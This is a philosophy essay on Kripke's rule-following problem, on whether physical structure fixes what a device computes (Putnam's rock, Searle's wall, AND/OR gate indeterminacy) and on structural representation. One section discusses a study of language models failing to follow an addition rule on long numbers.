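If someone had asked Jones for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. This is a fact about her dispositions, just as it is a fact about a glass that it would break if it fell. According to *dispositionalism*, she means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The theory should appeal to anyone who hopes physical organisation can end the regress, because Jones's dispositions come from the way her brain works and she does not have to interpret them. They also rule out quus as Kripke first defines it, since someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say 5.

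The sceptic can respond with a new function, *skaddition*. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. Skaddition gives the sum of any two numbers small enough for Jones to add, and 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition. Philosophers call this the finitude problem.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Boghossian's 2015 answer that we can imagine the same glass, unchanged, on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With a brain like that she could probably also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess,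 but we wouldn't conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

Kripke had considered a similar appeal to ideal conditions. If someone stuffed Jones's head with extra brain matter, we have no idea what she would do. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. We could stipulate that she still carries out her intention to add, but the sceptic asked what makes her intention an intention to *add*.

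Jared Warren's 2020 version of dispositionalism does better, because it does not require a bigger brain. As Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, explains, Warren distinguishes three ways of being disposed to give an answer:

- Jones has a *simple* disposition to answer 5 when someone asks for 2 + 3.
- She has a *complex* disposition to answer 3,997 when someone asks for 1,091 + 2,906, because she would get there by adding the digits column by column.
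- For two numbers with billions of digits she has only a *composite* disposition. She would not live to finish the sum, but for each column she is disposed to take the correct step, and those steps together would produce the sum.

Each step in column addition depends only on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. Jones could easily be disposed to take every one of them correctly. A step doesn't depend on its position in the number, so a finite set of dispositions can cover sums of any length.

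The sceptic can still reply that Jones may be following the rule "add column by column if the numbers have fewer than a trillion trillion digits, and otherwise answer 5". Her 200 dispositions are the same whether she follows this rule or the ordinary one, because she will never reach the exception. Warren could fairly point out that nothing in Jones corresponds to the exception, but this appeals to more than her dispositions. It assumes that when two rules fit equally well, she is following the one without the exception.

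### Mistakes and norms

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix what he means, he means a function that works like addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

Warren replies that only some dispositions count. According to *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024), Warren requires a response that a person would give in the great majority of normal situations and would still give after checking. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with the person's thinking. This deals with Jones's slips, since he would correct them on a second look, but not with Smith if he is sober and rested and gets 28 every time he checks. Warren could accept that Smith means something other than addition, which is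 not absurd if no amount of checking would change Smith's answer. But Warren would then have to say the same about everyone with a sufficiently stubborn misunderstanding.

Guardo asks why the dispositions that Warren selects should be the ones that fix meaning. When Jones is exhausted, she is disposed to answer some sums wrongly, and those dispositions are as real as the others. Together, her dispositions fit a strange function whose value depends on how tired she is. A dispositionalist cannot dismiss her tired answers because they do not reflect what she means, since the theory is supposed to explain what she means. We can use "normal" conditions to pick out the right answers only if we have an independent reason for preferring those conditions.

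Kripke's remaining objection is that dispositions concern what Jones *will* say, whereas meaning concerns what she *should* say. Philosophers disagree about how much this "should" involves. In 1989, Boghossian took it to mean only that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. On this reading the objection is close to the problem about mistakes, because being disposed to use a word in some way does not make that use correct. Others think meaning creates real obligations for speakers, an idea several philosophers reject altogether.

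Another demand is guidance. People usually speak intentionally, so what Jones means by "plus" should guide her and make 125 a reasonable answer from her own point of view. Reiland agrees that a mere disposition cannot do this, but argues that the demand applies to the use of words and not to the mind's most basic representations. Acting intentionally already requires representing things, so representing them cannot always be an intentional action. This seems right, and it matters for stored items in general, because a voltage in a chip or a pattern of activity in the visual system does not need to give anyone a reason. Finitude and error are still problems for a theory of what such items represent.

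### Containing an adding machine

Perhaps the mechanism that produces Jones's dispositions determines which function she uses. If her brain contains an adding machine, for example, the machine's design might settle the question. Kripke discussed this idea in a 1984 lecture attacking functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, much like a step in a computer program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out the lecture from a transcript.

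Burgess compares multiplication with *nultiplication*, which gives the product of two numbers if both are less than *N*, and zero otherwise. *N* is a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever receive inputs on which the two functions differ, and every real machine eventually wears out. A functionalist will want to say that a machine multiplies because it would give the product if it never malfunctioned.

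Kripke replies that a machine's physical properties alone do not determine whether it is malfunctioning. A machine that somehow received two numbers larger than *N* and printed 0 would be malfunctioning if its program was for multiplication, but working properly if it was for nultiplication. To know which outputs to ignore, we have to know which program the machine is supposed to run. We can ask the designers of an ordinary calculator, but we could not do this for an identical object that fell from the sky, and the brain had no human designer. Some philosophers think that natural selection can take the designer's place, but Burgess argues that it explains only what organs do and does not give them a purpose.

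### The eight-bit adder

A much smaller machine raises the same problem without any enormous numbers. Take eight copies of the Intel 8080's one-place adding circuit and connect them in a row, so that each passes its carry to the next. The device adds two bytes and returns a byte. For 200 + 100, the inputs and output are:

11001000 + 01100100 → 00101100

The output stands for 32 + 8 + 4 = 44. The sum is 300, which needs nine binary places, so the circuit for the eighth place has sent a carry of 1, worth 256, out of the end of the row. We can say either that the device adds and has *overflowed*, so that 44 is an error, or that it correctly computes addition *modulo* 256, in which 0 follows 255 as 1 follows 12 on a clock.

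Engineers also use a third reading. In the usual code for negative numbers, bytes that start with 1 stand for numbers from −128 to −1, and 11001000 stands for −56. The same operation is then −56 + 100 = 44, which is correct. The readings even disagree about which operations go wrong:

| What the device does | 11001000 + 01100100 → 00101100 | 01100100 + 01100100 → 11001000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds whole numbers from 0 to 255 | 200 + 100 = 44, wrong | 100 + 100 = 200, right |
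| Adds modulo 256 | 200 + 100 = 44, right | 100 + 100 = 200, right |
| Adds numbers from −128 to 127 | −56 + 100 = 44, right | 100 + 100 = −56, wrong |

The device accepts only 65,536 pairs of bytes, so an engineer could test all of them and list everything it is disposed to do. The difficulty here is therefore not finitude. The device gives the wrong answer for 32,640 pairs, just under half, if it is read as computing ordinary addition, but is never wrong if it is read as computing addition modulo 256. A dispositionalist who reads the function off the outputs has to choose the second reading, so an overflow can never be an error. Yet if the adder is part of a cash register that charges a customer 44 pence for two items priced at 200 and 100 pence, the total is certainly wrong.

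Appealing to ideal conditions does not settle which rule the adder follows either, because it returns 44 even when all its gates are working. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity, but any such defence has to do more than exclude breakdowns. A version of the device with a ninth place would return 300, but that version is an improvement only if the device is for adding whole numbers. For someone who wants addition modulo 256, the ninth place would make the answer wrong.

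We could look at where the last carry goes. If a wire takes it to a second adder, which handles the next eight places, the two adders together return 1 and 44, or 256 + 44 = 300. If the wire instead lights a lamp that makes the operator reject the result, this is evidence that 44 was an error. In another machine, the wire may lead nowhere and the byte may set the position of a wheel with 256 steps. Turning the wheel 100 steps on from position 200 brings it to position 44, so 44 is the right answer.

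These connections are part of the physical organisation, and they give us better grounds for a reading than the adder alone, but they don't exclude every alternative. The lamp might mark an error, or it might mark the end of a full turn, as a clock strikes at midnight. The operator's habit of rejecting the result supports the first reading, but we could ask whether that habit is a mistake. In practice, an engineer would find out what the designers intended or what the users need.

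### Naturalness, primitive norms and irreducible facts

David Lewis thought the sceptic had overlooked a difference between the functions themselves. In 1983 he proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning they correspond better to real similarities in the world. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding (computing quus) are not, because quus changes its behaviour at 57. On this view, when two interpretations fit a person's dispositions equally well, the more natural one is correct. This would also exclude Warren's rival rule, which has an exception for very long numbers.

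Lewis's proposal makes a substantial assumption about the world, though he did not invent natural properties for this purpose, since he also needed them for his account of scientific laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's doubt that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The eight-bit adder raises a further difficulty. Addition modulo 256 has no arbitrary exception like the one in quus, and it is not obviously less natural than addition. If anything, it fits the device's outputs better. Lewis's proposal is most convincing against gerrymandered rivals, and much less helpful when both candidates are functions that people use.

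Hannah Ginsborg keeps dispositions in her account but adds an attitude towards them. When Jones says 125, she also takes it to be the appropriate answer, given her earlier ones. Ginsborg calls the normativity in this attitude *primitive* because Jones does not need to grasp a rule first and check her answer against it. A child could have the attitude before understanding any rule. This helps to explain how Jones differs from a calculator, which prints 125 without any sense that the answer is appropriate.

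It is less clear that the attitude picks out the right function. Smith presumably thinks that 28 is an appropriate answer to 19 + 19, so on Ginsborg's account he seems to be right. Reiland also describes an objection that applies the sceptic's method to the attitude itself. Perhaps Jones takes her answers to be *quorrect* rather than correct, where being quorrect is the same as being correct until some future date and differs after that. Ginsborg replies that the concept of correctness is a special case that the sceptic cannot reinterpret in this way. Reiland thinks this reply needs more support, and suggests that an innate concept of correctness with an evolutionary history might supply it.

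A more radical response is that Jones means addition and no more basic fact makes this so. Kripke thought this "desperate". It does not explain how a state of a finite mind can determine the right answer in infinitely many cases, or how Jones can know which state she is in without inferring it from anything. Boghossian nevertheless concluded in 1989 that facts about meaning are real and cannot be reduced to other facts. Kripke rejects reductions one at a time, and their failure is a problem only if meaning has to reduce to something else.

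Tyler Burge, whom Reiland discusses, similarly treats representation as a basic notion in psychology, just as some notions in physics are basic, and holds that evolution has given us some of our abilities to represent. Defenders of irreducible meaning can still say useful things about when it arises. Some argue, for example, that nobody could have a language without having interacted with other people. But they give up on deriving meaning from physical organisation. Boghossian went further in 2015, arguing that if meaning is determinate, facts that do not involve meaning cannot fix it. On that view, a complete physical description of Jones's brain, behaviour and surroundings would leave open whether she means addition.

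### The community's practice

Kripke offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf. In it, he concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic asked for and instead describes when people say that someone means addition. We say this of Jones if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially for easy sums, and if her mistakes are of a familiar kind. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be too strange a mistake. The practice is useful because we rely on other people to go on as we do. For example, someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts rather than quounts.

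This describes well how we correct each other. It also explains why Smith is wrong about 19 + 19, since other people will tell him that he has forgotten to carry. It can also explain the different verdicts on the adder, because shopkeepers who use it for totals will complain about 44, while people who use it to turn wheels will not.

A community has also dealt with only finitely many cases. Its members might all be disposed to make the same mistake, and the sceptic can ask what their past agreement requires of them next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for readings on which "Jones means addition" has some function other than stating a fact. The sentence would still have correct and incorrect uses. One rule might allow people to say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs, and a rival rule might allow the same until next year and then require something else. Some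 fact has to determine that the first rule is in force, but the solution was supposed to do without facts of that kind.

George Wilson reads the solution differently. He thinks Kripke's argument defeats only the idea that people first pick out a property and then tie a word to it, so that the property settles all future uses. In his view there are still facts about meaning, but they get settled over time as people use the word. Critics reply that the sceptic can challenge these facts too.

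### Ten language models and a rule for addition

A language model learns to use "plus" from a finite collection of text, so its training raises the same question as Jones's past sums. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that a high score on a fixed set of questions therefore does not show that a model has acquired a rule. They tested ten models on tasks that keep the rule the same but change the inputs.

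In one task they put an explicit rule for addition in the prompt. The rule takes two numbers *A* and *B*, a carry *C* and a string of output digits *O*. At each step the model should add the last digits of *A* and *B* and the carry, write the last digit of the result at the front of *O*, keep any new carry, and remove the last digits of *A* and *B*. It then applies the same rule to what is left. For 95 + 17, it should go through these states:

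| *A* | *B* | *C* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

No digits remain in either number, so the model puts the remaining carry in front and answers 112. Longer numbers require more steps of the same kinds.

Barman and colleagues gave the models 100 sums at each length and asked them to write out every state. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90% of the answers right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct sequence of states, so even its correct answers usually did not come from following the rule as written. The paper's appendix reports no correct executions at all, so the exact count is uncertain.

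A typical case was 55900 + 40560. Qwen removed the digits of *A* and *B* correctly but wrote 0 at the front of *O* at every step, so its last state would have returned 100000. It then gave the right answer, 96460, which it must have obtained in some other way. The rule in the prompt still had some use. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen was right 26% of the time when asked only for the sum, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way.

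A second task tested stating a rule separately from applying it. The models had to turn word problems into formulas, then apply each formula to a new story with different numbers. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, which gives the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in the story had 13 digits.

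All ten are open models much weaker than the strongest systems, and Barman and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what language models in general can do. They are better evidence that a correct answer does not show how a model reached it. Checking a model's intermediate steps as well as its answers helps predict whether it will get longer sums right.

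Barman and colleagues also tested models on longer sums than those they were trained on. A small Qwen model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got 76% of sums in that range right, but none with 21 or 22 digits. When they gave it extra information about which digits line up, it got 73% of the longer sums right. They think the problem of plus and quus predicts the sudden drop, but Kripke's sceptic does not predict any drop. Jones answers 125, as everyone expects, and the sceptic asks what makes that the right answer given what she meant. We could ask the same question about a pocket calculator with enough digits, which would get every sum in these tests right.

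The wrong answers also do not show that a model means something other than addition. The small Qwen model's outputs fit some function that agrees with addition on many short sums and differs from it on long ones. We need a standard to say that the model is adding incorrectly at 21 digits rather than computing that other function correctly. Barman and colleagues take theirs from the ordinary meaning of "+", which people had settled on long before anyone trained the model. They note that a speaker takes part in a continuing practice of correction, while a model's test answers are only compared with a fixed record of past judgements. Developers can correct a model by training it further, which may make it add more reliably. The sceptic would then ask what makes it true that the training taught addition rather than a function that differs from it only on sums longer than anyone has tried.

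## Whether physical structure fixes which computation is performed

The eight-bit adder allowed three readings, but on all of them it was doing some kind of arithmetic. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that physical facts do not settle even that much. In an appendix, he tried to prove that every ordinary object, such as a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. If he was right, it is uninformative to say that a brain or a chip computes something, and we cannot use what it computes to explain what its states mean.

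### Putnam's rock

Putnam's proof concerns *finite-state automata*. In its simplest form, such an automaton is an abstract machine with a list of possible states and a rule for which state follows which. Take a counter with four states, which goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and then back to 0. On a simple definition, a physical object *implements* the counter if we can pair the object's states with the counter's so that they follow one another in the same order. A rock passes this test between 12:00 and 12:04:

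1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation from its surroundings always affects it slightly.
2. Let *r*₁ be the group of total states that the rock goes through in the first minute, *r*₂ the group for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, the four groups do not overlap.
3. Pair *r*₁ with 0, *r*₂ with 1, *r*₃ with 2 and *r*₄ with 3.
4. The rock now goes from *r*₁ to *r*₂ just when the counter should go from 0 to 1, and likewise for the other steps. So the rock implements the counter.

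The same method works for any other automaton without inputs:

| Minute | Rock | Counting up | Counting down | Blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*₁ | 0 | 3 | on |
| 2 | *r*₂ | 1 | 2 | off |
| 3 | *r*₃ | 2 | 1 | on |
| 4 | *r*₄ | 3 | 0 | off |

In the last column, "on" corresponds to the state "*r*₁ or *r*₃". Some critics object that this is not a natural state of a rock, much as Lewis objected to quus. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support their objection.

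Putnam had helped found functionalism in the 1960s, and he offered the proof as a reason to give it up. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, every rock would have one.

### Searle's wall

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

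Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A computer only needs states that can count as 0 and 1, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had written that a group of trained pigeons could supply them. Nobody suggests making a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. Searle concludes that a thing is a 0 or a 1 only when somebody treats it as one, not by its physical nature.

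Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar. He believed the deeper problem would remain, because someone would still have to assign roles to the states of even an ordinary computer.

### Chalmers on implementation

Chalmers replies to Putnam that whether an object implements an automaton depends on what it *would* do in other conditions as well as on what it does. A working counter goes from 0 to 1 whether or not a cloud passes over. The rock went from *r*₁ to *r*₂ in the exact conditions of that day, and it might have entered some other state in slightly different weather. Putnam had argued that *r*₁, together with the outside influences on the rock during the later minutes, determined what came next. Chalmers objects that information about those influences is not part of *r*₁.

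Putnam's method also leaves out any state that the automaton happens not to enter. Suppose the counter has a fifth state, "jammed", which leads back to 0. If the counter doesn't jam between 12:00 and 12:04, the method pairs nothing in the rock with "jammed".

Chalmers then shows that a simple object could meet both demands if it had a clock that runs reliably and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive readings can stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the dial at 2, they can stand for "jammed", 0, 1 and 2. Any automaton without inputs can be mapped onto such an object, because each of the automaton's states has only one possible successor.

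Inputs make the task harder. If pressing a button resets the counter to 0, a clock that ignores the button does not implement the counter. But an object that produces the right outputs would implement the counter if it also had a dial and a record of every press. Each history of presses leaves the object in a different state, and we can pair that state with whatever state the counter would be in after the same history. Oddly, if we add a dial and a record of inputs to a device that prints 0 whatever number it receives, the device then implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and prints 0 either way.

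Chalmers's solution is to require the object to have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation's state. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state has several components, and the rules specify how each component depends on the others. Written in binary, the counter has two components. The right-hand digit changes at every step, and the left-hand digit changes only if the right-hand digit was 1. An object that implements this needs a separate region for each digit, and the regions must affect each other as the rules require, whichever of the four combinations of digits the object starts from. A rock with a clock in each half would fail, because neither clock would respond to the other. Searle's wall almost certainly fails too, since WordStar requires a great many parts that interact in specific ways.

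In principle, an object could still count as implementing a computation trivially if every part kept a record of the earlier states of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps the object would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers suggests excluding even this case by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, which resembles Davies's condition on tacit knowledge, but he leaves the details open. He also accepts that one object can implement several automata at once, as a laptop does when it runs two programs. He considers this harmless because whether an object implements a given automaton is still an objective question.

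Not everyone agrees that unrealised possibilities matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. This weaker claim may matter for consciousness, since it is hard to see how blocking an unused connection could change what someone is experiencing. But a trace does not settle which computation took place, because a counter with a reset button and a counter without one both go 0, 1, 2, 3 if nobody presses the button.

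Another, simpler objection to Putnam's rock comes from *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*. An engineer decides which voltages in a chip count as 1 before running any program, and keeps to that decision for every program. For the rock, we have to work out the counter's states first and then assign them to the minutes. Jack Copeland made a similar complaint in 1996. Anyone who tried to write a letter on Searle's wall would need another computer running WordStar to work out what text the wall's states represented.

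### One gate, two functions

These replies deal with the rock and the wall, but they do not choose between two mappings that fit the same parts and the same transitions. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and is otherwise low (0.2 to 0.7 volts). What the gate computes depends on which level we count as 1:

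| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is AND. If high counts as 0, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR. Both mappings hold reliably for every possible input, and an engineer could adopt either before switching the gate on. The problem is much smaller than Putnam's, because swapping 1 and 0 doesn't let a gate implement arbitrary programs, such as a word processor.

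Some functions stay the same under the swap. A NOT gate, which turns high into low and low into high, is a NOT gate on either reading. But Fresco and colleagues show that such functions become rare as the number of inputs grows. There are 2^(2^*n*) functions from *n* binary inputs to one binary output, and only 2^(2^(*n*−1)) stay the same. That is 4 in 16 for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five.

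The Intel 8080's one-place adding circuit is among the exceptions. Its carry is 1 when at least two inputs are 1, its sum is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and both rules remain true if we swap 1 and 0 throughout. The eight-bit adder is not an exception, because its first circuit has no carry to receive and an engineer has to hold its carry input low. On the swapped reading, this low voltage is a permanent carry of 1, so the device always gives one more than the sum (modulo 256). For example, the bytes that stood for 200 and 100 now stand for 55 and 155, and the output stands for 211.

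The same indeterminacy arises without binary digits. Suppose the output voltage of a box is always the sum of its two input voltages. If each voltage stands for its number of volts, the box can add 2 and 3 to get 5. If each stands for ten raised to that number, the box multiplies 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. Fresco and colleagues argue that part of a neuron that locusts use to detect approaching objects is like this box. They don't regard the indeterminacy as a defect. A scientist who thinks the neuron multiplies has to look beyond it, for example at neighbouring cells, for evidence that its inputs are logarithms.

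### Task, physical pattern or function

Oron Shagrir thinks that the wider task determines what a device computes. In one version of his main example, a device with three voltage levels returns low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle otherwise. If we count middle and high as 1, the device computes OR. If we count only high as 1, it computes AND.

Suppose a burglar alarm uses this device to combine the signals from two motion sensors, where low means no movement, middle means slight movement and high means strong movement. If the siren sounds at any output above low, it responds to movement at either sensor, so the device computes OR. If the alarm calls the police only at a high output, it responds to strong movement at both sensors, so the device computes AND. If the owner connected both the siren and the telephone, the device would compute both functions at once.

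Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends the view that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, which stomachs and hurricanes lack. This fits how engineers describe their devices. But if this view is right, we cannot use computation to explain what a state represents, because we need to know what the state represents before we can say what the device computes.

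For the plain two-level gate, the task may largely settle which computation is performed. Suppose each high input means that one of two lift doors is closed, and the motor runs only when the gate's output is high. We can say that the gate checks whether both doors are closed (AND) or whether at least one is open (OR), and both descriptions give the same safety rule.

Dewhurst (2016) argues in *Individuation Without Representation* that only the physical pattern is determinate, and that this pattern is enough to identify the computation. Dewhurst compares a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high with its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. Either could serve as an AND gate in some machine, but an engineer who found both in the same machine could tell them apart by their voltages. Whether either gate counts as AND or OR is a separate question that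 depends on its context.

On this view, two gates that work at different voltages perform different computations, and so do an electrical gate and one that runs on water pressure. Fresco and colleagues find this implausible. Dewhurst admits that the argument might even imply that no two devices ever perform the same computation, and suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter. The view avoids Shagrir's circle because it identifies a computation without mentioning content. But this leaves out what was in dispute, since a pattern of voltages does not include a 1, a 0 or a sum.

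Gualtiero Piccinini instead holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to a rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. The rule need not mention what the states represent, and a rock has no parts with such a function. The account also allows for errors. If a faulty calculator prints 13 for 7 + 5, Piccinini can say that it has failed to add, which is its function, whereas an account like Chalmers's seems to imply that it has computed some other mathematical function.

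A gate's function does not automatically settle whether it computes AND or OR. Its function may be to give a high output only when both inputs are high, which is compatible with either computation. Dewhurst reports that Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's device implements several computations, and that context determines which one best explains what the device does. We could look for the gate's function in the larger machine, but then we need to know where that function comes from. Neither a locust nor Kripke's calculator from the sky has a designer we could ask.

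Frances Egan argued that an adding machine involves numbers only under an interpretation, but she is a realist about computation. Shagrir complains in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan has not yet said what she thinks about these indeterminate cases.

### Does computation need a mapmaker?

Searle doubted that anything computes by its own nature, and recent work raises similar doubts. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, by the same author as *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues that neuroscientists can legitimately use computational models to study the brain, but that it is problematic to claim that neural systems literally compute. This is a fair warning, since a computer can model a storm without the storm computing anything. But Chalmers's conditions are about how a system's parts affect one another, so we can use them to ask whether a brain computes without relying on how useful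 the models are.

Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) goes much further and argues that all computation depends on a conscious being. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that the paper does not represent the company's views and was downloaded more than 28,000 times within six weeks.

Lerchner distinguishes *discretization*, in which a transistor physically settles at a stable voltage, from *alphabetization*, which assigns such voltages to symbols like 0 and 1. He argues that only a *mapmaker*, an active agent with experiences, can assign symbols. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series could stand for a melody, the same melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the device determines which. He concludes that computation cannot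 produce consciousness, because computation needs a mapmaker who is already conscious.

The melody example is good evidence that the voltages do not fix what they stand for, but weaker evidence about computation, because the device goes through the same transitions on every reading. Lerchner also holds that it takes a mapmaker to treat 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol. But the next gate in the circuit can respond to both in the same way, even with nobody there. Dewhurst relies on this when he suggests that the physical differences that matter are those the machine's own processing parts can detect. Similarly, transfer RNAs were matching codons long before any organism had a concept of a symbol. Lerchner could answer that all this is only discretization. If so, much of what engineers call computation can go on without a mapmaker, and the mapmaker contributes the meaning.

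Even then, it does not follow that only a conscious agent could supply the meaning, since Shagrir's tasks or Piccinini's functions might supply it instead. Lerchner replies to Piccinini that grouping physical states into an alphabet always requires someone outside the mechanism, but that is the claim Piccinini denies.

A reply posted on LessWrong, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* (2026), argues that it is absurd to think conscious AI is impossible, because biological brains are not magical. This misses Lerchner's position. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, and denies only that running a program could make it conscious.

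Lerchner also grants that cameras and mechanical arms can link a robot's internal symbols to particular things in the world, though he does not think this would give the robot experiences. The voltages in the melody example lack such a link.

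## Structural correspondence between internal states and the world

Resemblance might link an internal pattern to particular things in the world. On a street map, the dot for the station lies between the dots for the church and the school, just as the station lies between the church and the school. Several philosophers think that some brain states represent things similarly, by mirroring their structure. If they are right, premise 1 of the regress argument is false, because a pattern could have content by matching the world, without anyone interpreting it.

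The resemblance has to be abstract, since brain states for nearby places need not lie near each other in the brain. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual definition. Take some vehicles *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, with a relation *V* that holds between some of them, and some things in the world with a relation *H*. There is a *structural correspondence* between the two if some function *f* pairs each vehicle with a thing in the world so that, for any two vehicles,

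*V*(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*ᵢ), *f*(*v*ⱼ))

On a street map, the relation *V* between two points might be "less than a centimetre from", and the relation *H* between the places they represent might be "less than 100 metres from". The two relations can also differ in kind. In a diagram of who knows whom, a line between two dots corresponds to acquaintance between two people.

### Newman's objection

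In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any collection of things with the right number of members has a relation among them with whatever structure we like.

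Suppose a device has four internal states, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 volts. We can pair these states one-to-one with the cities of Florence, Milan, Naples and Rome in 24 ways. One way pairs them, from lowest voltage to highest, with Rome, Florence, Naples and Milan. Under this pairing, "has a lower voltage than" corresponds to a relation that each city has to every city after it in that list. This relation may have no name, but it is a relation on Russell's definition, and it matches the voltages exactly because we built it from them. We can build such a relation for each of the other 23 pairings too. Saying only that the device's states correspond structurally to the cities therefore says little more than that there are four of each.

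Russell could try to exclude relations that are merely lists of pairs. Newman considers four objects named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and a relation that connects *a* to each of the other three but does not connect those three to one another. We could define this relation by listing its pairs, but the two objects in each pair also have names from different alphabets. To exclude it, Russell would have to call it trivial and other relations important. Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect.

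Philosophers of mind are in a better position than Russell, because they can examine both the device and the cities and name the relation they mean. The four cities form 16 ordered pairs (counting each city paired with itself), so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations between two cities, and only 24 of these put all four in a strict order. "Is further north than" is one of the 24, but it would not be if two of the cities were on the same latitude. The claim that the voltages mirror this relation could therefore have been false. The claim is stronger if something has already fixed which state goes with which city, for instance if each state comes on in a different city, because only one of the 24 possible pairings puts the voltages in order from north to south.

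But several relations that we can name would do equally well:

| State | North to south | Largest population first | Alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | Milan | Rome | Florence |
| 2 volts | Florence | Milan | Milan |
| 3 volts | Rome | Naples | Naples |
| 4 volts | Naples | Florence | Rome |

The 2-volt state corresponds to Florence in the first of these orders and to Milan in the other two. Sometimes more than one pairing fits even after we have chosen the relation. In another of Newman's examples, four people form a ring in which each knows only the two neighbours. If four states also form a ring, eight of the 24 ways to pair states with people preserve who knows whom, because rotating or flipping the ring keeps the same people next to each other.

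A theory on which states represent whatever shares their structure also has trouble explaining error. Suppose someone builds the device to list the cities from north to south but mistakenly puts Rome before Florence. The resulting order exactly matches some other relation among the cities. If that match determines what the states represent, the list contains no error, just as the simplest causal theory implied that Joan was right when she took a fox for a cat.

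### Making use of the match

In 1996, Robert Cummins described a toy car that shows how to narrow down what an internal structure represents. A card with a winding slot moves through the car as it drives, and a pin in the slot steers the front wheels. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a track, the car reaches the end without hitting the sides. Reshaping part of the slot makes the car crash at the corresponding place. The slot may also match the course of a river, but how well it matches the river doesn't affect how the car drives.

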